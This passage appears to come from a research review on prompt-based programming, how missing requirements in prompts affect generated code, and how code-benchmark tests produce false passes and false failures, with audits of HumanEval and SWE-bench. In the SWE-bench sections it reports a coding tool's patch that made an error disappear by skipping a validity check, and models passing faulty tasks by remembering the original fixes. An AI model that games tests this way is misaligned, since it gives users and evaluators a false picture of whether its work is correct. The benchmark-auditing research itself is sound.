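*Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* comes closer to testing the skill practiced in Promptly, and it found that a 45-minute lesson can help. Participants attempted eight Promptly problems, attended one of two randomly assigned sessions, and then attempted a parallel set of problems. One session taught prompt-based programming and included three prompt-writing exercises. In the other, students traced how Python code runs. Both covered filtering, conditionals and edge cases, which are unusual inputs that a general description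 can easily miss.

This design can show that teaching improves performance on new problems, but it cannot isolate the effect of test feedback, because both groups used Promptly in the first test and the lesson combined explanation with extra practice.

A gain straight after a lesson may also fade. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) studied a different skill, writing prompts that ask an AI to act as a tutor. Part of the score was for telling the AI what role to play. In the most successful of four conditions, students gained 60 percentage points on this part right after instruction, but on a later test they were only 23 points above their starting level. In two other conditions, gains of 48 and 46 points shrank to 5 and 11. The later test was a single question on a topic outside the course, so students may have forgotten what they learned or had trouble applying it to unfamiliar material.

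Studies of understanding also suggest that performance during practice can be a poor measure of what people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a programming experiment in which access to AI improved results during training by 1.67 standard deviations, a very large effect. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had used it averaged 61.3% and the others 62.9%, practically the same. A week later, the AI group did somewhat better at modifying code, but the evidence for this was marginal. Using AI had not set the students back, but their results with it had made them look much more capable than they were alone.

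The review also covers an experiment in which Hou and colleagues gave material on construction engineering to 95 undergraduates who had taken no related courses. Students who used AI with a structured guide to prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a later unassisted test than those who had only the lecture slides. Students who used AI without the guide scored only 0.09 higher. As in the requirements study, people learned more with guidance than by practising alone, although this test covered construction engineering, not prompting.

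### Precise description or trial and error

The main reason to expect a failed test to teach precise description is that it gives a person a particular case to think about. Several students who attempted `speak` saw from the test that T had not changed, and improved their description by adding that T looks like 7. But that detail does not help with the next problem. To write a better first prompt there, they would have to draw a more general lesson, perhaps that "similar-looking" is too vague and needs a list of replacements. The test result does not contain that lesson, but a teacher or tutor can state it, which may be why the requirements training helped with new tasks.

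The opposing view is that the loop rewards trial and error because every passing prompt gets the same feedback. The student who got `scramble` to work with an empty description received the same success message as someone who had explained the function perfectly. Prather and colleagues propose generating several programs from each prompt and accepting the prompt only if they all pass. With three programs, a prompt that works 20% of the time would be accepted less than 1% of the time, and one that works 90% of the time would be accepted 73% of the time. Resubmitting a poor prompt would then rarely succeed, but a good prompt would sometimes fail.

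The evidence so far supports a modest version of the first view. Test results help some people repair their current description, while others keep rearranging words until the code passes or they give up. There is little evidence that such repairs alone lead to better first prompts later, but few researchers have tested for this in a way that could detect it.

### An experiment that could settle it

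*The Right Kind of Help* (Ghosh, Malva and Hooshyar, 2025) used a suitable design to study a different skill, visual programming. In the study, 398 pupils in grades 4 to 7 did programming tasks with one of three kinds of feedback or none, then harder tasks without feedback. All three kinds helped during the first phase. In the second, pupils who had received feedback as quizzes tended to do better on new kinds of task than the others, a difference the first phase alone could not have shown.

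For prompting, the experiment would randomly assign beginners to four groups, which would practise on the same problems for the same length of time. One group would see the failed tests, another would learn only whether the code had passed, a third would learn what kind of information the prompt lacked, and a fourth would get no feedback. Everyone would then write one prompt for each of several new problems, without revising it. The researchers would run each prompt many times on the same model and use hidden tests to estimate its pass@1, so that lucky passes would not count as learning.

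If seeing the failed tests teaches students to describe tasks better, those who saw them should write better first prompts than those who learned only whether they had passed. If it mostly encourages persistence, they might solve more problems during practice but do no better on the new ones. Comparing them with the third group would show whether people need someone to name the missing information. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether any gain lasts, and a separate test in which students explain or correct unfamiliar code would measure understanding.

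Some of the new problems should describe a situation in words or pictures instead of giving test examples. Otherwise, any improvement might only mean that the students got better at working out a function from its tests, which is of little use to someone who starts with their own idea of what a program should do.

The experiment would need more people than the studies of direct teaching had. Suppose students' average pass@1 on the new problems has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The researchers would then need about 63 students in each group, or roughly 250 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. Several of the Auckland courses were large enough for that.

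## How much must a prompt say before the code passes?

Someone who has learned to describe a task more fully still has to decide how much to write. Researchers can measure how much extra detail helps by changing only the description and keeping the problem, model and tests the same. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) do this in *More Than a Score* with a method called PartialOrderEval.

### From a bare signature to a full description

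Zi and colleagues applied the method to HumanEval and to two sets of 60 problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming in C++. One set requires serial programs, which do one thing at a time, and the other requires programs that split the work among several processor cores using OpenMP, a standard tool for parallel programming.

For each problem, GPT-4.1 read the original prompt and the reference solution and wrote a long, step-by-step description, which became the fullest prompt. The shortest prompt had no description, only the function signature and any code the function needed. The researchers made another 39 prompts by cutting down the fullest one:

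- seven summaries, with limits between 10 and 200 words
- 16 random selections of its paragraphs, which kept between 20% and 80% of them
- 16 versions with a block of sentences removed, again between 20% and 80% of the text

This makes 41 prompts per problem, and the same hidden tests grade the code from all of them. The researchers generated one program from each prompt, so a model's score is the share of problems it solved. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

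| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Fullest description | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| Original benchmark prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval, most of the improvement came early, with the score reaching 79.9% at 50 words and 86.0% at 100. It peaked at 200 words and fell with the fullest description. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may confuse the model, but the evidence is weak because the drop was only ten problems, with one program per problem. On the OpenMP problems, the score was still rising at 200 words.

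Length is only a rough measure of what a prompt contains. The original HumanEval descriptions average 231 characters, or about 40 words, yet they did better than the 50-word summaries, perhaps because they include examples. The signature alone was more useful for the OpenMP problems than for HumanEval, although the OpenMP problems are harder. Many of them are well-known computations, so a function name such as `prefixSum` identifies the task.

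### The task or the method?

A prompt can describe what the code should do or how it should do it, like the comments that students wrote for Copilot. The most detailed prompts in PartialOrderEval say a lot about how, because the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for "a hint for how to implement" each solution.

One ParEval problem asks for a prefix sum, in which each output number is the total of the inputs so far. The original prompt includes an example:

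```
input:  1, 7, 4, 6, 6, 2
output: 1, 8, 12, 18, 24, 26
```

This is enough to show what the function should return. The 25-word summary of the fullest prompt instead explains how to do the calculation in parallel, by splitting the list into chunks, computing running totals for each chunk separately and then correcting the results. One core could turn 1, 7, 4 into 1, 8, 12 while another turns 6, 6, 2 into 6, 12, 14. Adding 12, the first chunk's total, to each of the second chunk's running totals gives 18, 24, 26.

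Even a short summary can include the method. For the inverse Fourier transform, which reconstructs a signal from its frequencies, the ten-word summary is "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform." This describes how to compute the inverse by reusing an existing function for the forward transform and adjusting the numbers before and after. A user who knew only what result they wanted could not have written it.

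The researchers also selected the fullest prompts in a way that favoured this model. They edited or regenerated any prompt with which Qwen2.5-Coder-14B succeeded less than 80% of the time, including 19 of the 60 OpenMP prompts. The model later solved 58 of the 60 problems. Without the repairs, it might have solved as few as 39 (65.0%), slightly below its score with the original prompts. This worst case assumes it would have failed all 19, but a prompt that works less than 80% of the time can still pass in a single run. In the serial set, the researchers repaired only six prompts, and the same worst case is 88.3%, still above the 80.0% for the original prompts.

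Selection doesn't explain the whole gain, because models that weren't used in it also improved. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 30.0% of the OpenMP problems with the original prompts and 42.9% with four-fifths of the paragraphs from the most detailed prompts.

The curves alone can't show whether stating the task or describing the method helped more, because longer summaries contained more of both. Comparing the fullest prompts with the originals helps separate them. On HumanEval, a detailed method added nothing to the original description, which suggests that stating the task was enough for these short functions. The ParEval prompts that Zi and colleagues print also state the task clearly, yet the models did much better with the fuller versions, so much of the gain on parallel programming probably came from the method. A direct test would compare two descriptions of equal length,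 one with only the required behaviour and the other with the steps as well.

A reference solution also contains choices that neither the task nor any necessary method requires. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these incidental choices: things the solution does that the prompt leaves open. A description based on the solution can turn them into requirements.

### A machine runs the loop

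Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, also looked for what prompts were missing, but they started from failures. They used HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that draw on many software libraries. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, went through an automated version of the test feedback loop:

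1. The model tried each task ten times, and the researchers kept only the tasks it failed every time.
2. The model received its failed code and the test errors, and wrote new code. It had up to five rounds to pass.
3. If it passed, the model used the original prompt, the failures and the working code to write a better prompt.
4. The researchers ran the new prompt ten times and kept it if at least one program passed.
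5. They compared the old and new prompts by hand and sorted the differences into categories.

After the ten failures, 2,369 combinations of model and task remained. The models repaired the code in 986 of them and then wrote a successful prompt for 690. Luck can explain few of these successes, even though a prompt needed only one pass in ten, because the researchers had also run each original prompt an eleventh time before the repairs began, and none of those programs passed.

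Unlike the students, the model produced working code first and then derived a prompt from it. It therefore already had a solution when it wrote the prompt, as GPT-4.1 did in PartialOrderEval.

One MBPP task shows what this can add. The original prompt asks for a function that converts a decimal number to binary, as a string with no leading zeros. A programmer might write:

```python
def decimal_to_binary(n):
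    return bin(n)[2:]
```

Python's `bin` function returns `'0b101'` for 5, where `0b` marks a binary number. The `[2:]` drops those two characters and leaves `'101'`. But for −5, `bin` returns `'-0b101'`, and dropping the first two characters leaves the meaningless `'b101'`.

GPT-4o mini's rewritten prompt says that the function should handle positive and negative integers, put a minus sign before the binary form of negative ones, and return `'0'` for zero.

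| Input | Result of the code above | Result the new prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | `'101'` | `'101'` |
| 0 | `'0'` | `'0'` |
| −5 | `'b101'` | `'-101'` |

Changing the last line to `return format(n, 'b')` gives all three results. But the original prompt does not specify how to handle −5. The function could reject negative numbers or return 11111011, which is how a computer stores −5 in eight bits. The rewritten prompt specifies one of several reasonable behaviours.

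### Ten kinds of addition

Midolo and colleagues grouped the changes into ten guidelines. The percentages are shares of 627 rewritten prompts, and they add up to 199% because prompts had about two kinds of change on average.

| What the new prompt added or changed | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic detail | 57% | The formula for Jacobsthal numbers |
| Input and output format | 44% | The exact labels for a chart's axes |
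| More examples | 24% | Calls with empty lists |
| Conditions on the result | 23% | A minus sign before negative binary numbers |
| Libraries and what to use them for | 19% | A particular kind of dictionary for counting letters |
| Errors to raise | 12% | An error if a product is missing |
| Firmer wording | 9% | "Must" instead of "should" |
| Conditions on the input | 7% | A backup folder with enough space |
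| Consistent names | 3% | "Target" instead of "destination" for the input `target` |
| Both cases of a condition | 1% | "If N is less than…" instead of "otherwise" |

Algorithmic detail can define the task or specify a method. Jacobsthal numbers begin 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 11, and each later one is the previous number plus twice the one before that. Adding this definition to a prompt defines the task, because someone who doesn't know it can't tell what the function should return. Another prompt included an instruction to look for a number's divisors only up to its square root, which is a faster method for the same task. Because the 57% covers both kinds of detail, it doesn't show how often the models needed help with the method.

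The shares also don't show which additions were necessary, because the researchers did not remove them one at a time. A prompt might have worked just as well without its firmer wording. Still, changes to the wording alone were uncommon, which fits the evidence that students' prompts mostly lacked clues.

Midolo and colleagues then surveyed 50 practitioners from their professional network. Respondents said they most often specified the input and output format and the conditions on inputs and results, and least often used firmer wording. Many considered examples useful, but only 48% said they added them to at least a quarter of their prompts. Seven mentioned supplying context about the rest of the software. Tasks based on isolated functions were unlikely to reveal the need for this. The survey covered habits and opinions, and the researchers did not test whether people who follow the guidelines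 get better code.

### What only the tests reveal

When the researchers drew up the guidelines, they excluded additions that contained the code itself, because these would give the model the answer. They also excluded requirements so specific that someone could know them only by reading the tests. Only developers who write tests first would have that information. These exclusions may be why the analysis covers 627 prompts instead of 690.

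The second exclusion was hard to apply consistently. The chart example required the horizontal axis to be labeled "Frequency [Hz]", and nobody could infer that exact text from a general request for a chart. The minus sign in the binary example is easier to guess, but the original prompt doesn't require it either. The researchers kept both.

For a user without the tests, the guidelines are therefore a list of questions, such as what should happen with a negative number or an empty list. People writing software for their own use can answer from their own needs, but those whose code must pass someone else's hidden tests may have to guess. The percentages understate how often this happens, because the researchers removed the clearest cases from the analysis.

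### Do stronger models need less detail?

Zi and colleagues found that larger models generally reached a given score with less detail in the prompt. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on ten models by deleting one requirement from each prompt. On HumanEval, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 96.3% to 86.6%, and the score of CodeLlama-7B, a much smaller and older model, fell from 37.2% to 29.3%.

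With one requirement missing from the prompt, GPT-5 mini's score fell by 9.7 percentage points and the weaker model's by 7.9. Akli and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently less affected. But relative to their scores with complete prompts, the weaker model lost about a fifth and GPT-5 mini a tenth. With a requirement missing, GPT-5 mini also scored slightly higher than the study's best open model did with complete prompts. Like GPT-4o on the students' prompts, the stronger models could fill some of the gaps but not all.

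The same kind of deletion had little effect on LiveCodeBench, where the average loss was 0.9 points instead of 11.8. Contest problems often repeat the same information in the description, the input limits and the worked examples. If one is missing, a model can often recover the information from the others.

Sometimes deleting a requirement helped. In one problem about visiting every city on a road network, a model's program gave 14 for an example whose answer was 11. After the researchers deleted the limits on road lengths, the model used the right formula. They suggest that the limits had triggered the wrong solution. They may be right, but the broader evidence is weak. On LiveCodeBench, deletions fixed an average of 29 programs per model and broke 39. Twenty-seven problems improved for at least two models, compared with about 30 expected if the improvements were spread across problems at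 random.

A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) found that making system prompts more specific did not consistently improve the code, and that it changed the behaviour of larger code models more than that of smaller ones.

Missing requirements also matter in larger projects. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same 480 projects with different amounts of initial information. The agents could ask for missing details, but doing so only partly made up for starting with a vague request instead of a full specification.

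Even recent models fail when a specification leaves out something the tests demand. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 had each failed eight times. The researchers found and rewrote 294 specifications with such gaps. With the rewritten specifications, GPT-5.6 solved 75 of the tasks. Technical failures stopped the checks on the other 219 before they finished.

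### Conventions and arbitrary choices

A stronger model can help most when the missing information follows a common convention. For example, it might reasonably default to two decimal places for a grocery bill, but the prompt or some other source would have to specify that the shop's bread is exempt from sales tax.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found a similar difference in tasks such as explaining code and giving travel advice. Models reliably met 41.1% of requirements that the prompt did not state. They met 70.7% of format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% of those that applied only in certain situations. The strongest of the three models, o3-mini, met 44.7% overall. Updates could also change which unstated requirements a model met. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it.

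Code can fail its tests even when the model interprets the prompt sensibly. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a HumanEval task so that it asked for the product of a number's digits. For 3526, that is 3 × 5 × 2 × 6, or 180. But the original task was to multiply only the odd digits, so the tests required 3 × 5, or 15. A model can't infer the "odd" condition from the new description, however well it reasons. It might remember the condition from training, though, so passing the tests on an incomplete HumanEval prompt doesn't always show that the model inferred what was missing.

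Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on MBPP+ fell from 79.7% to 39.1% when the prompts left out one or more requirements. On HumanEval+, where the vaguer prompts still included examples, it fell only from 92.9% to 87.9%. The MBPP+ tests accepted only one reading of each underspecified prompt, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model had become worse at programming.

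Running an incomplete prompt again may not reveal that something is missing. One unmodified MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. For the list 3, 7.5, "milk", a program could return 7.5, the largest number, or 3, the largest whole number. The models Richter and Papadakis tested consistently chose the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number. When Claude wrote ten programs for each incomplete MBPP+ prompt, all ten behaved alike on the test inputs in 66.1% of tasks. A user who saw the same answer ten times could easily think the prompt was clear.

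## Do the tests check what the prompt asked for?

The models that returned 7.5 as the maximum of 3, 7.5 and "milk" did what the prompt asked and still failed the tests. The opposite can also happen, when a program passes although it does not do what the person wants. Three sets of programs help to keep these cases apart:

- W contains the programs that do what the person wants.
- P contains the programs that do what the prompt asks.
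- T contains the programs that pass the tests.

A false pass is a program in T but not in W. A false failure is a program in P but not in T. Running the tests shows only whether a program is in T.

Some false failures are useful, like the one that led the student to add rounding to the `total_bill` prompt. That function was in P but not in W. If a program is in both P and W, a failure can lead the person to correct something that was already right.

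### A wrong pass and a wrong failure

One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a function that ChatGPT wrote for it. In shortened form, it works like this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
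```

The function sorts the shared elements, but its last line turns the sorted list back into a set, which has no fixed order. Small numbers often come out in ascending order anyway, so the function passed the original tests. It fails on the lists that Liu and colleagues added, shown in the last row.

| First list | Second list | Correct result | Function's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
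| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

Someone who saw only the original tests pass would stop there, and might remember the prompt as an example of good wording. Here the prompt was fine and the code was wrong. With the grocery bill, the tests also passed, even though the prompt used the vague word "shorten", so a false pass can hide a fault in either the prompt or the code.

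A false failure appears in a task that Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, used to study how models revise their code after feedback. The task first asks for a function, `below_zero`, that detects whether an account's balance ever becomes negative. It then asks for a main function that extends the check to several accounts. A correct solution might look like this:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
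    balance = 0
    for amount in operations:
        balance += amount
        if balance < 0:
            return True
    return False

def below_zero_main(accounts):
    return any(below_zero(a) for a in accounts)
```

This solution fails because the tests call a function named `any_account_below_zero`, a name that doesn't appear in the prompt. The prompt mistakenly repeats the signature of `below_zero` where it should give the main function's signature.

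Claude Sonnet 4.6 named its main function `below_zero_main` on the first attempt. The feedback showed the failed call, and on the second attempt the model changed the name, kept the logic and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash received the same feedback and failed all five times. Its fourth answer described the repeated name as a copy-paste error but still used it.

What a person would learn from this failure depends on how much of the test they can see. If they see the call, they can add the name to the prompt, which solves this problem but won't help with the next one. If they learn only that the code failed, they will probably look for a mistake in their description of the balance and rewrite a part that was correct. Even the detailed feedback in this study ended with an instruction for the model to "fix the general logic", though the logic was already correct.

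Yen and colleagues found 15 such tasks among their 100 coding tasks and excluded them when they compared models. Including them would have made feedback look more useful than it normally is, because without feedback a model could pass them only by guessing the name.

### More tests for HumanEval

Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus in 2023 to find false passes, and used it to create HumanEval+. It generated tests for each problem in four steps:

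1. ChatGPT read the reference solution and some existing test inputs, then wrote about 30 new inputs that covered difficult cases.
2. A program made small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more.
3. The system discarded inputs that the function was not meant to handle, such as a negative number where the task assumes a positive one. The researchers wrote these conditions by hand for 83 of the 164 problems.
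4. The system ran the reference solution on the remaining inputs and used its results as the expected answers.

The last step works only if the reference solution is right, and Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's own solutions. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid and included this condition:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
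```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejected the 31st of every month, including 31 December. None of the original tests exposed the mistake. The researchers wanted new tests to catch incorrect programs that had passed the original ones, but correct programs would have failed any tests generated from this solution. To avoid this, they rewrote and tested all the solutions.

Almost every score fell on the new tests. The table shows four of the 26 models, with one program per problem.

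| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |

The two CodeLlama models scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests, but both overtook it on the new ones. They led by only six and two problems out of 164, and GPT-4 remained well ahead of all three.

The choice of tests mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also made a smaller set with about 16 tests per problem instead of 764, partly by keeping tests that had caught other models' mistakes. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its result with the full set. When they chose tests only by code coverage, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, so those tests missed most of its errors.

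### Patches that pass and are still wrong

In SWE-bench, the benchmark built from real bug reports, a model writes a patch, or set of code changes, for an existing project. A patch can cause problems far from the lines it alters, but Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the benchmark ran only the test files that the original developers had edited for their fix. When the researchers ran all the projects' tests on patches from three coding tools, 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed.

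They then had a language model write tests to find where the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. The tests found differences in 29.6% of the patches. A patch that behaves differently can still be correct, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that weak tests had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

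In one case, a user of SymPy, a Python mathematics library, reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers fixed this by correcting the check for imaginary numbers. The tool's patch also stopped the error, but it did so by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. As a result, it accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary, and the benchmark had no test for that.

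Later audits looked at more systems. *UTBoost* (2025) added generated tests to SWE-bench Verified, the expert-checked subset, and corrected the software that reads the test results. This exposed 169 patches that should have failed and changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions. The top two agents' scores fell only slightly, from 55% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a larger effect. They generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches from the top 30 agents that had previously passed. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable, because an added test can be too strict.

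A project's maintainers may reject a patch for reasons that tests don't cover. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes), 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

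The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68%. METR treated this rate as the maximum, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when the maintainers judged their patches than when the tests did.

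The maintainers rejected some of these patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have revealed. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Maintainers also want code to be readable, which running it does not show.

The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and each had one attempt without reviewer comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so the result does not measure what current agents can do with feedback.

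### Tests written for somebody else's fix

False failures are common in SWE-bench because each task's tests were written to check one particular fix. Someone reports an issue in an open-source project, and a developer later submits a pull request with a fix and some tests. SWE-bench uses those tests to grade the model's patch, but the developer wrote them already knowing which names and messages the fix used.

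OpenAI describes a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, whose issue asks for diagrams that use the code's type information. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A patch that produces the right diagrams without a function of that name fails with an import error. This is the same problem as with `any_account_below_zero`, but here nobody made a mistake in the issue, because a user reporting a problem has no reason to name a function that doesn't exist yet.

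OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives another example. In an issue for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user points out that a setting called `copy` has no effect and asks if they have missed something. The test requires a warning with exact wording, including the version in which the developers will remove the setting. They settled on that wording while discussing the fix, and the model isn't given that discussion.

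A test can also cover a problem that the task doesn't describe. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 software developers, who reviewed 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks. Three developers assessed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for underspecified descriptions. The screening excluded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems.

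OpenAI selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing hard tasks does not fully explain the improvement.

The screening still missed many faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks were flawed. OpenAI's 2026 audit suggests that this estimate was too low. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

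The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that o3 found hardest, so it does not apply to the other 362. But it amounts to 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the 500-task benchmark was faulty.

A model may pass a faulty task because it remembers the original fix. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. Signs that models remembered fixes were one reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

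### Repairing the successor

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI first recommended and then rejected, adds written requirements and descriptions of new interfaces to each issue. These additions should reduce the guessing, but many tasks are still faulty. Several groups have audited the 731 public tasks, and their counts of faulty tasks differ widely.

| Audit | What it counted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents with human review | Broken tasks | 200 (27%) |
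| OpenAI, software engineers | Broken tasks | 249 (34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | Tests that could reject a correct fix | 258 (35%) |
| *One to More, More to One* (2026) | Tasks excluded on published evidence | 113 (15%) |
| Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 (66%) |

The highest figure is not a count of false failures. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main fault was in the grading software or the environment where the code ran. In another 141, or 19% of the benchmark, the tests required something the instructions did not state. The lowest figure counts only faults with published evidence about the individual task. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for announcing its findings without saying which tasks were broken, and only one of the 113 exclusions relies on OpenAI's audit.

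Aggarwal and Hu tried to make such audits cheaper. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method found 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound tasks.

The method also flagged 117 tasks, or 23%, in SWE-bench Verified. One is about a date field in Django that crashes when someone enters a very large year. The only requirement in the issue is that the field not crash, but the test requires the result to be exactly `0-0-0`. A patch that returned the date as entered, which Django already does with other invalid dates, would fail.

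Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests for the flagged tasks in Verified, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Some of these patches may still have been wrong, since looser tests can also accept incorrect code. When the researchers had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is better evidence than the 61% alone that the original tests had rejected correct patches.

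METR found far fewer false failures. In its study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one issue. But 27 issues are too few to rule out a much higher rate, and maintainers can reject working code for its style. Aggarwal and Hu looked specifically at tasks where they suspected the tests were at fault, so their 61% does not apply to failures in general.

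Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, have produced the most thorough repair so far. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. Their rule was that the instructions must state any new behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the original fix achieves it. In one task, the instructions led models to report an application's name as `Sample.app`, while the test required `Sample`. The team added an instruction to remove the ending. They discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the developers had written their code, because explaining the requirement would have given away the solution.

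A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a program from the revised instructions. The team kept the revision only if this program passed the hidden tests. This helps show whether the instructions are sufficient, but one passing program does not prove that every correct program would pass.

The new version has 642 tasks, and the best models solve nearly all of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, and Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems tested, 87.2%. On a set of 51 harder tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%, so the benchmark can still distinguish weaker systems from stronger ones. But it has little room to measure improvement among the best systems.

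### When imperfect tests are good enough

Tests are cheap to run, and researchers can apply the same ones to every model. Few groups could afford to recruit maintainers or hire 23 engineers each time a new model appears. Even tests with errors can rank models correctly, as long as the errors affect all the models equally.

Suppose the tests pass 10% of incorrect programs and fail 10% of correct ones. A model that writes correct programs 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. One that does so 40% of the time scores 42%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better model still scores higher.

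More generally, let p be the share of a model's programs that are right, a the share of wrong programs that pass, and b the share of right programs that fail. The model's score is then

**score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a**

If a and b are the same for two models, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. The better model therefore scores higher as long as a + b is less than 1.

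Tests can rank models in the wrong order if the tests' error rates differ between models. Suppose one model is right 50% of the time and has memorized the names in the original fixes, so the tests never reject its correct programs. Another is right 55% of the time, but the tests reject 15% of its correct programs because it uses different names. If the tests also pass a tenth of each model's wrong programs, the first model scores 55% and the second about 51%, even though the second is right more often.

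The audits suggest that large differences between models usually remain after the tests are improved. GPT-4 stayed first after EvalPlus added its tests, and *UTBoost* left 34 of 45 leaderboard positions unchanged. METR also says that benchmarks carry some signal and are useful for comparing models. Small differences are less reliable, particularly near the maximum score. If models could solve the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified only by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement, the highest score they could earn honestly would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was already close, at 80.9%.

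The defence is weakest when someone reads a score as the share of real work a model can do. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would give each of the top 30 submissions between 33 and 60 more solved tasks. These two errors may partly cancel, so a total score could be roughly right even if many individual results are wrong.

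A person revising a prompt sees individual results, where the errors do not cancel. With tests that make both errors a tenth of the time, the chance that a failed program was actually right depends on the model:

| Model's programs that are right | Programs that fail | Failed programs that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 7% |
| 60% | 42% | 14% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |

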